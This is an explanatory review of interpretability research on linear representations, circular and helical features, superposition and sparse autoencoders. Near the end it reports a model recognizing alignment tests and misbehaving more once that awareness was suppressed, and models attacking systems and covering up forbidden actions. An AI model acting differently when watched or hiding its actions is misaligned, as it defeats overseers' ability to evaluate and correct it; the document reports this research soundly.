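Park and colleagues relate the two arrows by changing how angles are measured. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable because all four words in the table exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word can be both French and Russian in the required sense. A causal inner product is any replacement for the dot product that makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, it also converts each concept's measuring direction into the arrow to add.

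To find such an inner product, Park and colleagues assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its language tells us almost nothing about its gender. This leads to the formula

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v,$$

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. For the four words above,

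$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -4\\ -4 & 8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by the inverse gives (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1), the arrow we found by hand. Its dot product with the language direction (1, 1) is zero, so the two concepts are now perpendicular.

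What this repairs is the arbitrariness of ordinary angles. Replacing every γ by $A\gamma$ and every λ by $(A^{-1})^\top\lambda$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but alters ordinary dot products between concepts. The causal inner product stays the same, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors and cancels the effect of $A$:

$$(Au)^\top (A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,A^\top)^{-1}(Av) = u^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v.$$

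In effect the formula whitens the word vectors.

This fix has limits. Many inner products make separable concepts perpendicular, and Park and colleagues picked the simplest without a principle for preferring it. Their method also needs pairs of single words that differ in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. One pair can also differ in several concepts at once. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and whitening can make them more so. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore argues that the right angles reported for concepts would appear almost anywhere. This makes perpendicularity between two separable concepts weak support for the theory,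 and experiments that test what the directions do provide better evidence.

### Word pairs and family trees

Park and colleagues ran such experiments on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. They tested 27 concepts, including plurals, verb forms, capital cities and translations. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from all the other pairs and checked whether that pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up with the concept's direction far better than random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, which relates an object to one of its components and seems to have no direction.

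The directions could also be used to detect concepts and to change the model's output. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed from the output word vectors alone, separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". When Park and colleagues added the converted male⇒female direction to the context vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five. Adding this direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king", so it did not affect capitalization.

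This applies to the last layer, where softmax encourages linear structure. Most experiments, however, find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem. They also describe a case in which the result depended heavily on the choice of feature. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, and looked for a direction for whether a square held a black or a white piece. Linear probes were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which on its own would have suggested a non-linear code. When the researchers tested instead for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy reached 99%.

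Current evidence covers the middle layers and concepts richer than word pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies of named things, such as Osaka within Japan within Eastern Asia. They fitted a matrix that approximates how the model computes the vector for a parent ("Japan") from the vector for its child ("Osaka"). Running the matrix backwards on the parent's vector gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the children's vectors. To check that the matrix had captured the relation rather than memorized places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.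 They used only facts that the model already got right.

They asked two questions of each direction. Does a child's vector have its largest dot product with the direction of its true parent? And if one subtracts "part of France" from the vector for "Paris" and adds "part of Germany", does the model then find Germany more likely than France? For Llama 3.1 8B the results were:

| Domain | Parent identified | Parent identified by a standard linear classifier | Edits that succeeded |
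|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 65% |
| Organizations | 93% | 72% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% |

An edit changed the model's prediction for the baseball player Hank Aaron to soccer, but an edit meant to change LeBron James's sport to tennis left the prediction as basketball. Across four models, reading information from the directions sometimes worked much better than editing with them. In Qwen3 14B, the largest model, the directions identified the parents of 80% of organisms, but only 12% of the edits worked.

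These results support the hypothesis for concepts like "in Asia", each of which gets a direction. But for the relation "is part of", no single arrow leads from every place to its parent, the way (1, 0) leads from every male word to its female counterpart in the toy table. Sakata and colleagues need a matrix that uses 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the several thousand in these models' vectors. The subspaces also differ between domains, such as places and baseball players, although the arrangement inside each is similar. Even matrices don't capture every relation. Lee and colleagues cite work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that a linear map works for pairs that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, and tends to fail for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

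### Days on a circle

The days of the week don't fit on a line, because the last day is followed by the first. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have features that need two or more dimensions. Any two one-dimensional features can be plotted together and look like one two-dimensional feature, so a definition of multi-dimensional features has to exclude such cases.

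Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. For example, a place's latitude and longitude are roughly independent, while breeds of dog are never active together if each text mentions only one. They call any other feature irreducible and count it as a single feature, however many dimensions it has.

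Concepts arranged in a circle can still be described by two independent features. Suppose the four seasons are equally common and sit at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). Knowing the first coordinate gives no information about the second, so the square is two independent yes-or-no features. Seven days evenly spaced around a circle can't be separated this way, because however we rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

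Real activations never satisfy such definitions exactly, so the paper turns them into two scores. The first is how much information the first coordinate gives about the second, measured at the rotation that minimizes it. This was 0.95 bits for the weekdays in GPT-2, compared with 0 for independent coordinates. The second score is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow band, which is high when one part of a feature is usually switched off. The weekdays scored 0.475, lower than most candidates.

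To find candidates, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few learned directions. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but nearly every point on it needs both, and the training penalizes using many directions at once. The autoencoder therefore does better to learn a separate direction for each part of the circle. These directions lie close together, so the method groups directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilds the activations from one group at a time and looks at the shape of the result. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, ranked by a combination of the two scores, the weekdays came 9th, the years of the 20th century 15th and the months 28th. All three formed circles in the right order. Few of the other high-scoring groups made sense to the researchers, who don't know whether such features are rare or whether the method misses them.

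A circle is a convenient shape for calendar arithmetic. Number the days from Monday = 0 and put day $a$ at the angle $2\pi a/7$, which makes each day a step of 51.4°. Tuesday is then at (cos 51.4°, sin 51.4°) = (0.62, 0.78). Adding three days means turning by 154.3°, which a matrix can do:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.90 & -0.43\\ 0.43 & -0.90\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.62\\ 0.78\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}-0.90\\ -0.43\end{pmatrix}.$$

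The result lies at 205.7°, four steps from Monday, which is Friday. The same turn takes Saturday to Tuesday without any special rule for the end of the week. No fixed arrow can do this, because the arrow from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43) and the one from Tuesday to Friday is (−1.52, −1.22). So "three days later" has no single direction, unlike male⇒female.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then took the vector for the starting day, moved its position on the circle to that of another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as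 much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five dimensions in which the vectors varied most. They also tried points that don't correspond to any day, at many angles and distances from the centre, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

This is good evidence that the plane carries the starting day. It's less direct evidence of a rotation, because the interventions change the input to the calculation and don't trace the steps that follow. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts right, so a model can have a circle even if it can't do the arithmetic.

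A different explanation of the circles, based on word statistics, accounts for this. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Word-embedding methods compress a table of such frequencies into a few dimensions by keeping its strongest patterns. When the frequencies depend only on distance around a cycle, these patterns are waves, and plotting the cosine and sine of the slowest wave against each other gives a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The geometry survived in embeddings of moderate size even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentions two months, which suggests that the months' relations to other words, such as those for seasons, carry the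 same pattern. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, generalize the argument to other symmetries and derive a sphere for celestial objects. We should therefore expect a circle of months in any model that learns from ordinary text, whether or not it ever has to count months.

It is also unclear whether the gaps between the days mean anything. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lands on the Tuesday side of Monday, which Engels and colleagues take as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers the possibility that the surrounding text shifts all seven days together, pushing some of them into the gaps. To distinguish the two explanations, the paper uses nearly 50,000 passages that end in a weekday, swaps in each of the seven days, and subtracts their average to remove any common shift. If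 the gaps are then empty, the days are seven categories in a circular order, and the ring between them is an artefact of the plot.

On either view, the circle refutes only the one-dimensional form of the hypothesis, because it lies in a plane and a linear map can read off both coordinates. Engels and colleagues agree. They would still treat an activation as a sum of a few features, but would let each feature have more than one dimension. Yao and colleagues also consider circles compatible with linearity, since an invertible matrix maps planes to planes just as it maps lines to lines.

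### Counting characters and adding numbers

A single direction would seem ideal for representing a quantity that only increases, such as a count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined such a count in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first put online in October 2025. Much of the text that language models train on has lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line ends, the model must track how many characters the line already has, even though it receives whole tokens and no image of the page.

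A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately without revealing the shape of its representation. After the first layer, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and plotted the averages, the points formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. Both findings are correct. Height alone is enough to tell which step of a spiral staircase someone is on, even though the staircase is not a straight line.

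The curve lets attention detect when two quantities match, which a line couldn't do. To calculate how much room is left, the model compares the current count with the line width, and attention compares vectors by their dot product. If each quantity were a length along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to count × width, which keeps growing as the count grows. On a unit circle, the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the points coincide. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the dot product is largest when a certain number of characters remains. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate. The model then represents the room left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates the words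 that fit from those that don't.

Interventions support this account. Erasing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the activation within those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The account may not fit other models as well. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to the character count in another language model and got an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but only 0.18 when the range went up to 300. Erasing the helix did little damage on lines of ordinary width and more on wider ones, so that model seems to have another way of handling ordinary widths.

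Numbers themselves lie on a more elaborate curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion weights add numbers below 100. They described the vector for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix times the list

$$\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big),$$

which is one straight direction and four circles. The circles work like the hands of a clock. Take 27 + 35. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252° and 35 at 180°, and the sum of the angles is 432°, or 72° after a full turn. That is two tenths of the way round, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 126°, which add up to 223.2°, the position of 62. The slower hand gives the rough size of the answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, while on the faster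 one they are 36° apart. (For whole numbers, the circle with period 2 has only two points, so evenness gets an ordinary direction after all.)

To check that the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix's vector for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21. The real vector raised it by 8.34, the nine dimensions in which the vectors varied most by 6.13, and a curve built from powers of $a$ by 3.09. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the last position, a group of middle MLP layers combines them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. For multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5, the nine dimensions worked better than the helix, so the models' vectors for numbers must have further structure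 that the helix leaves out.

The line-length curve and the number helix both refute the claim that every feature is one direction, but they are compatible with each feature having its own linear subspace, of about six dimensions for line length and nine for numbers. Unlike the circle, both contain a direction along which the quantity increases steadily, so a researcher who found that direction first could reasonably have stopped there and missed the rest of the representation.

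### The onion

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes small networks that read a sequence of tokens one at a time into a single running vector and then repeat the sequence. The smallest networks distinguished the positions in the sequence by magnitude, storing each token at a different scale. The expected solution was a separate subspace for each position.

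Decimal digits show how such a code can work. The sequence 3, 7, 2 becomes 3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72. A decoder outputs the largest part, 3, subtracts it, multiplies the remainder by ten and repeats. All three digits are stored along the same line at different scales. No weighted sum can extract the second digit, because that digit rises from 0 to 9 and drops back to 0 ten times as the number goes from 0 to 10. The paper compares its networks' code to an onion because the layers are nested and any direction cuts through several of them.

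This refutes the strong hypothesis, including its multi-dimensional form, but it is little evidence of how common such codes are. Networks with 48 or 64 units found only the onion solution, while those with 128 to 1,024 units learned a separate linear subspace for each position. The smaller networks seem to store tokens on top of one another because they have too few dimensions to separate them. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and has much less need to pack a sequence into one, so onions may be rare in language models. They would also be easy to miss, since most of the usual methods are designed to find only lines and subspaces.

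### Directions that flip during a conversation

So far, each direction has kept the same meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for "factuality" in Google's Gemma 3 models, mainly the version with 27 billion weights. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and ran each one with both answers filled in. They then trained a linear classifier to tell factual from non-factual answers using the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the classifier's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences. The total, which they call the margin, is positive when the true answers score higher overall along the classifier's direction and negative when the false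 answers do.

In the first test, a user announced that it was opposite day, and the assistant gave two false answers. The margin on new science questions then turned negative, as did the margin of a similar direction for "ethics". These directions might have tracked only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new classifier on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, so that it had to find a direction that sorts true from false in both.

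The new direction flipped as well. The researchers replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, an assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed positive throughout, while the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in step:

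| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

It made little difference whether Gemma or another model had written Gemma's side of the conversation. When two copies of Gemma argued over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. After the chakras conversation, one more exchange in which the assistant criticized its earlier answers moved the margin partway back, though it stayed on the wrong side. But a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the margin. The flips were somewhat weaker in the version of Gemma with 12 billion weights and almost absent in the one with 4 billion, so the effect may grow with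 a model's ability to adapt to context.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role, which suggests that the direction may represent what the current speaker believes. Someone playing opposite day knows the truth and says the reverse, and a novelist doesn't believe that people live inside the sun, so in both cases the direction still separates true statements from false ones. The assistant in the chakras conversation does believe in chakras, so there the direction would follow that belief instead of the facts. On this reading, the direction's meaning never changed, and "factuality" was the wrong name for it. The name seemed right because the speaker's beliefs match the facts in short, ordinary prompts.

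A further experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers found a direction, at the position just before the answer, that predicted whether the model would say "yes". Adding it with no prior conversation made "yes" more likely. Adding it after the chakras conversation made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. The later layers therefore processed the same direction differently depending on the context. The study covers only a few conversations, and it doesn't identify the mechanism behind either kind of reversal.

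A direction's meaning therefore holds only for the kinds of text on which someone has checked it. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a linear representation should name the model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and state whether the model uses the feature or it can only be read from that layer. Lampinen and colleagues' results show that the set of inputs must include the conversation so far. A lie detector built on the factuality direction would have passed its tests on short prompts and on opposite day, but would then have marked the assistant's claims about chakras as true.

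## How can a layer hold more concepts than it has dimensions?

A space with 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another. If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer of that width could represent at most 4,096 concepts, which seems few for a model that can discuss topics as varied as baseball players and the rules of Othello. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network fits in the extra features by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

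### Five directions in a plane

Draw five arrows of length 1 from the origin of a plane, 72° apart, and let each represent a feature. The layer's vector is the sum of the arrows for the active features. To read a feature, take the dot product of its arrow with that vector. The result should be 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, but overlap changes the readings:

| Active features | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
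|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0° and 72° | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 0° and 144° | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one active feature, a threshold removes the errors. An MLP neuron can subtract 0.31 from a reading and set negative results to zero. Doing this to every reading leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. The same threshold gives exactly the right answer when the neighbours at 0° and 72° are active. When the features at 0° and 144° are active, both drop to zero and only the inactive feature between them remains. Half of the ten possible pairs fail this way. If all five features are active, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when none is active, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

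Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. If each of the five features is active half the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on 81% of inputs. If each is active 1% of the time, two or more are active on 0.1% of inputs.

Storing more features than dimensions also depends on the decoder having a threshold. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features in one dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. A decoder with a threshold reads positive values as one feature and negative values as the other, and it fails only when both are active and cancel. This happens less often when the features are rarer. A purely linear decoder cannot account for more than half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

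Two random directions usually overlap a lot in a plane, but in 4,096 dimensions their dot product is typically only about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 in size. If 20 features are active, each changes the reading of any other feature by about that much, up or down at random, so their combined effect is typically √20 × 0.016 ≈ 0.07. An inactive feature's reading would therefore almost never cross a threshold of 0.5.

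### The 2022 toy model

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. The inputs were artificial lists of features, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed a list $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and reconstructed $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the learned offset $b$ can act as a threshold. The training loss was the squared error, with a larger weight on features the researchers declared important.

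With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. In a version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share dimensions, starting with pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the same network never represented more than the five most important features.

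Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The tidy shapes, at least, seem specific to the set-up. According to Shi and colleagues, changing the loss replaces the small polygons with one large block of overlapping features, and correlated features can form clusters or rings. The rings resemble the circles of weekdays and months in language models, so superposition and circular features need not be rival explanations.

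### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide a layer must be to hold a given number of features. They give each feature $i$ two vectors. The representation vector $a_i$ is what the layer contains when the feature is active, and the probe vector $b_i$ is what reads the feature. If the features have values $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the activation is $\sum_j z_j a_j$, and the reading of feature $i$ is

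$$\hat z_i = \sum_{j} z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j).$$

Linear representation means that the activation is such a sum, while linear access means that every reading $\hat z_i$ is within a small error ε of the true value $z_i$. Linear access requires $b_i\cdot a_i$ to be close to 1 and $b_i\cdot a_j$ to be close to 0 for every other feature $j$, but the representation vectors may overlap heavily. For example, if "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (1, 1), the vectors are only 45° apart, but the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still recover both features exactly.

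Linear representation doesn't guarantee linear access, although Elhage and colleagues treated it as if it did. If two features are represented as +1 and −1 in one dimension, both have a linear representation, but no linear probe can read either accurately.

The gap between linear and unrestricted decoding grows with the number of active features. Suppose there are $m$ features with values between −1 and 1, at most $k$ are active at once, and the decoder must succeed on every possible combination. If any decoder is allowed, a layer needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder searches all the lists of feature values that could have produced the vector for the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. A linear probe can't do this. Garg and colleagues proved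 that for linear access, about $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough and about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ are necessary.

The proof that $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough uses random directions of length 1, with each feature's probe equal to its representation vector. If the dot product of every pair of directions is below ε/$k$ in absolute value, then $k$ active features can change any reading by at most $k$ × ε/$k$ = ε. The chance that the dot product of two random directions in $d$ dimensions exceeds δ in absolute value is at most about $2e^{-d\delta^2/2}$, and there are about $m^2/2$ pairs. With slightly more than $4\ln m/\delta^2$ dimensions, there is a good chance that no pair exceeds δ. Setting δ = ε/$k$ gives $4k^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions.

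The lower bound must hold for every choice of vectors, including choices where probes and representation vectors differ. The products $b_i\cdot a_j$ form a table whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table has at most $d$ independent rows because the vectors have only $d$ entries. By a theorem of Alon's, such a table must also have a sizeable entry off the diagonal if $d$ is small. The same is true of the part of the table belonging to any large group of features, so every large group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/$k$. If we draw a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair, every large group of points contains a line, and Turán's theorem then implies that the graph has many lines. Some probe must therefore respond to at least $2k$ other features, and at least $k$ of these push its reading in the same direction. Activating $k$ of those features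 and no others makes the error larger than ε.

For a million features with 20 active at once, ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, the formulas give:

| | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Any decoder, enough | $k\log(m/k)$ | about 310 |
| Linear access, enough | $k^2\log m$ | about 8,000 |
| Linear access, necessary | $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ | about 1,400 |

Doubling the number of features to two million raises the number of dimensions needed only from 8,000 to 8,400, but doubling the number of active features to 40 raises it to 32,000. A layer can therefore represent a very large number of concepts, as long as not many are active at once.

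The constants are large. For an error of at most 0.5, the random construction needs about 88,000 dimensions, although 4,096 seemed ample for 20 active features in the earlier estimate. That estimate was for a typical set of 20 features, while the theorem also covers the worst set, in which the errors from all the overlaps add up in one reading. Adding a threshold to each probe doesn't change the lower bound much, because a threshold helps more with typical inputs than with the worst ones. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses this difference between typical and worst cases to predict that a language model should make more mistakes on combinations of concepts whose directions are unusually close together.

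### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that can compute "A and B" for every pair of yes-or-no features. Each neuron connects to a random selection of features, adds them up, subtracts 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it is active only if at least two of its features are. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both A and B gives a reading of "A and B". Other active features can set off some of those neurons, but this is rare if few features are active. The required width grows as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, so with enough features the construction needs fewer neurons than giving each pair its own. For a million features, though, that power is already about 25 billion, which makes the construction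 impractical as a design.

Computing with features can take far more dimensions than storing them. In the survey's account of work by Adler and Shavit (2024), a layer can store $m$ sparse yes-or-no features in about $\log m$ dimensions. To be able to compute any chosen list of $m$ pairs of these features, a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width of about $\sqrt{m\log m}$. If $m$ is one million, again ignoring constants, storage takes about 20 dimensions and computation about 4,500.

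It is less clear when training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Shi and colleagues report that later work traced the advantage to the network's random embedding, which mixed the features slightly and so changed the task. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. In a follow-up without mixing, a network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the others. Training on the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more heavily, led the features to share neurons, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron handling 10 to 12 features.

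### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover their directions from a large collection of activation vectors. It works in four steps:

1. The encoder multiplies an activation vector $h$ by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$. The list $z$ has one entry, called a latent, for each direction in the dictionary, and usually has many more entries than $h$.
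2. A sparsity rule keeps most latents at zero. Some versions penalize the sum of the latents, and others keep only a fixed number of the largest.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions, $\hat h = W_d z + b_d$. The columns of $W_d$ are those directions, usually of length 1.
4. The loss measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original and, in the first kind of version, adds the penalty: $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce it.

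The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. The arrow at 72° is (0.31, 0.95). A dictionary containing the plane's two axes can rebuild it exactly with a penalty of 0.31 + 0.95 = 1.26, in units of λ. A dictionary containing the five arrows needs only one latent, for a penalty of 1. The lower penalty pushes training toward the arrows. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate each latent most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common.

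In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They argued that the typical direction was interpretable and that several did not correspond to any single neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, extended the work to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The method again produced many interpretable directions, and turning some of them up or down changed the model's output.

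### What the dictionaries miss

The rebuilt activations leave out information that affects the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's residual stream with an autoencoder's version usually reduced next-word prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Autoencoders may have improved since then, but later work still has the problem. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes how researchers who trace a computation through autoencoders add "error nodes" for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. These nodes make the totals match the original model, but nobody has explained what they contain.

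The loss can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 0.3) for poodles or (0, −0.3) for terriers. A dictionary with a "dog" direction and a direction for each breed's difference from it rebuilds a poodle with a penalty of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. A dictionary with one direction per breed needs only one latent to rebuild a poodle, with a penalty of √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04. The second dictionary has the lower penalty even though it has no latent for "dog". With more latents available, training can keep splitting concepts into narrower ones.

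Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can also produce different dictionaries. Shi and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failures. Many dictionaries can rebuild the activations about equally well, so a low loss doesn't show that a dictionary contains the model's own features. The survey cites an analysis in which even the best possible solution recovered the true features only when they were extremely sparse. It also cites autoencoders whose directions barely changed from their random starting values but which scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

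Curves, such as the circle of weekdays, cause another kind of splitting. If only one latent is active at a time, it takes 32 directions to keep the error below 10% everywhere on a circle. Someone inspecting those latents one by one could easily miss the circle.

The results on practical tasks were also disappointing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind, where the team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable latents would perform better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make a model forget chosen information also went poorly. The team still found autoencoders useful for exploring a model when they didn't know what to look for.

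### Two laboratories change their aims

In the same post, from December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped pursuing a complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal, because it thought this was still far out of reach while partial understanding was already useful. It also blamed the way it had measured progress. For months it had improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would let anyone do. It now prefers to test methods on concrete tasks where success would matter for safety.

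Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers needed only one useful direction and didn't have to explain the rest of the network. Nanda and colleagues don't claim that more ambitious work is useless. One reader objected in the comments that choosing projects by their expected payoff steers people away from deep discoveries.

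Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's long-term aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey first gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

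These are reasons to doubt that a full decomposition is the best use of a team's time, but they don't settle whether superposition is real. Researchers also haven't abandoned autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a project on a new type and calls the method a valuable tool.

### Evidence from real models

A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions has far more token vectors than dimensions, so most of those vectors must overlap. This is the easiest case for superposition because each position starts from just one token. It is much harder to establish whether the middle layers also store thousands of more abstract concepts this way, with many active at once.

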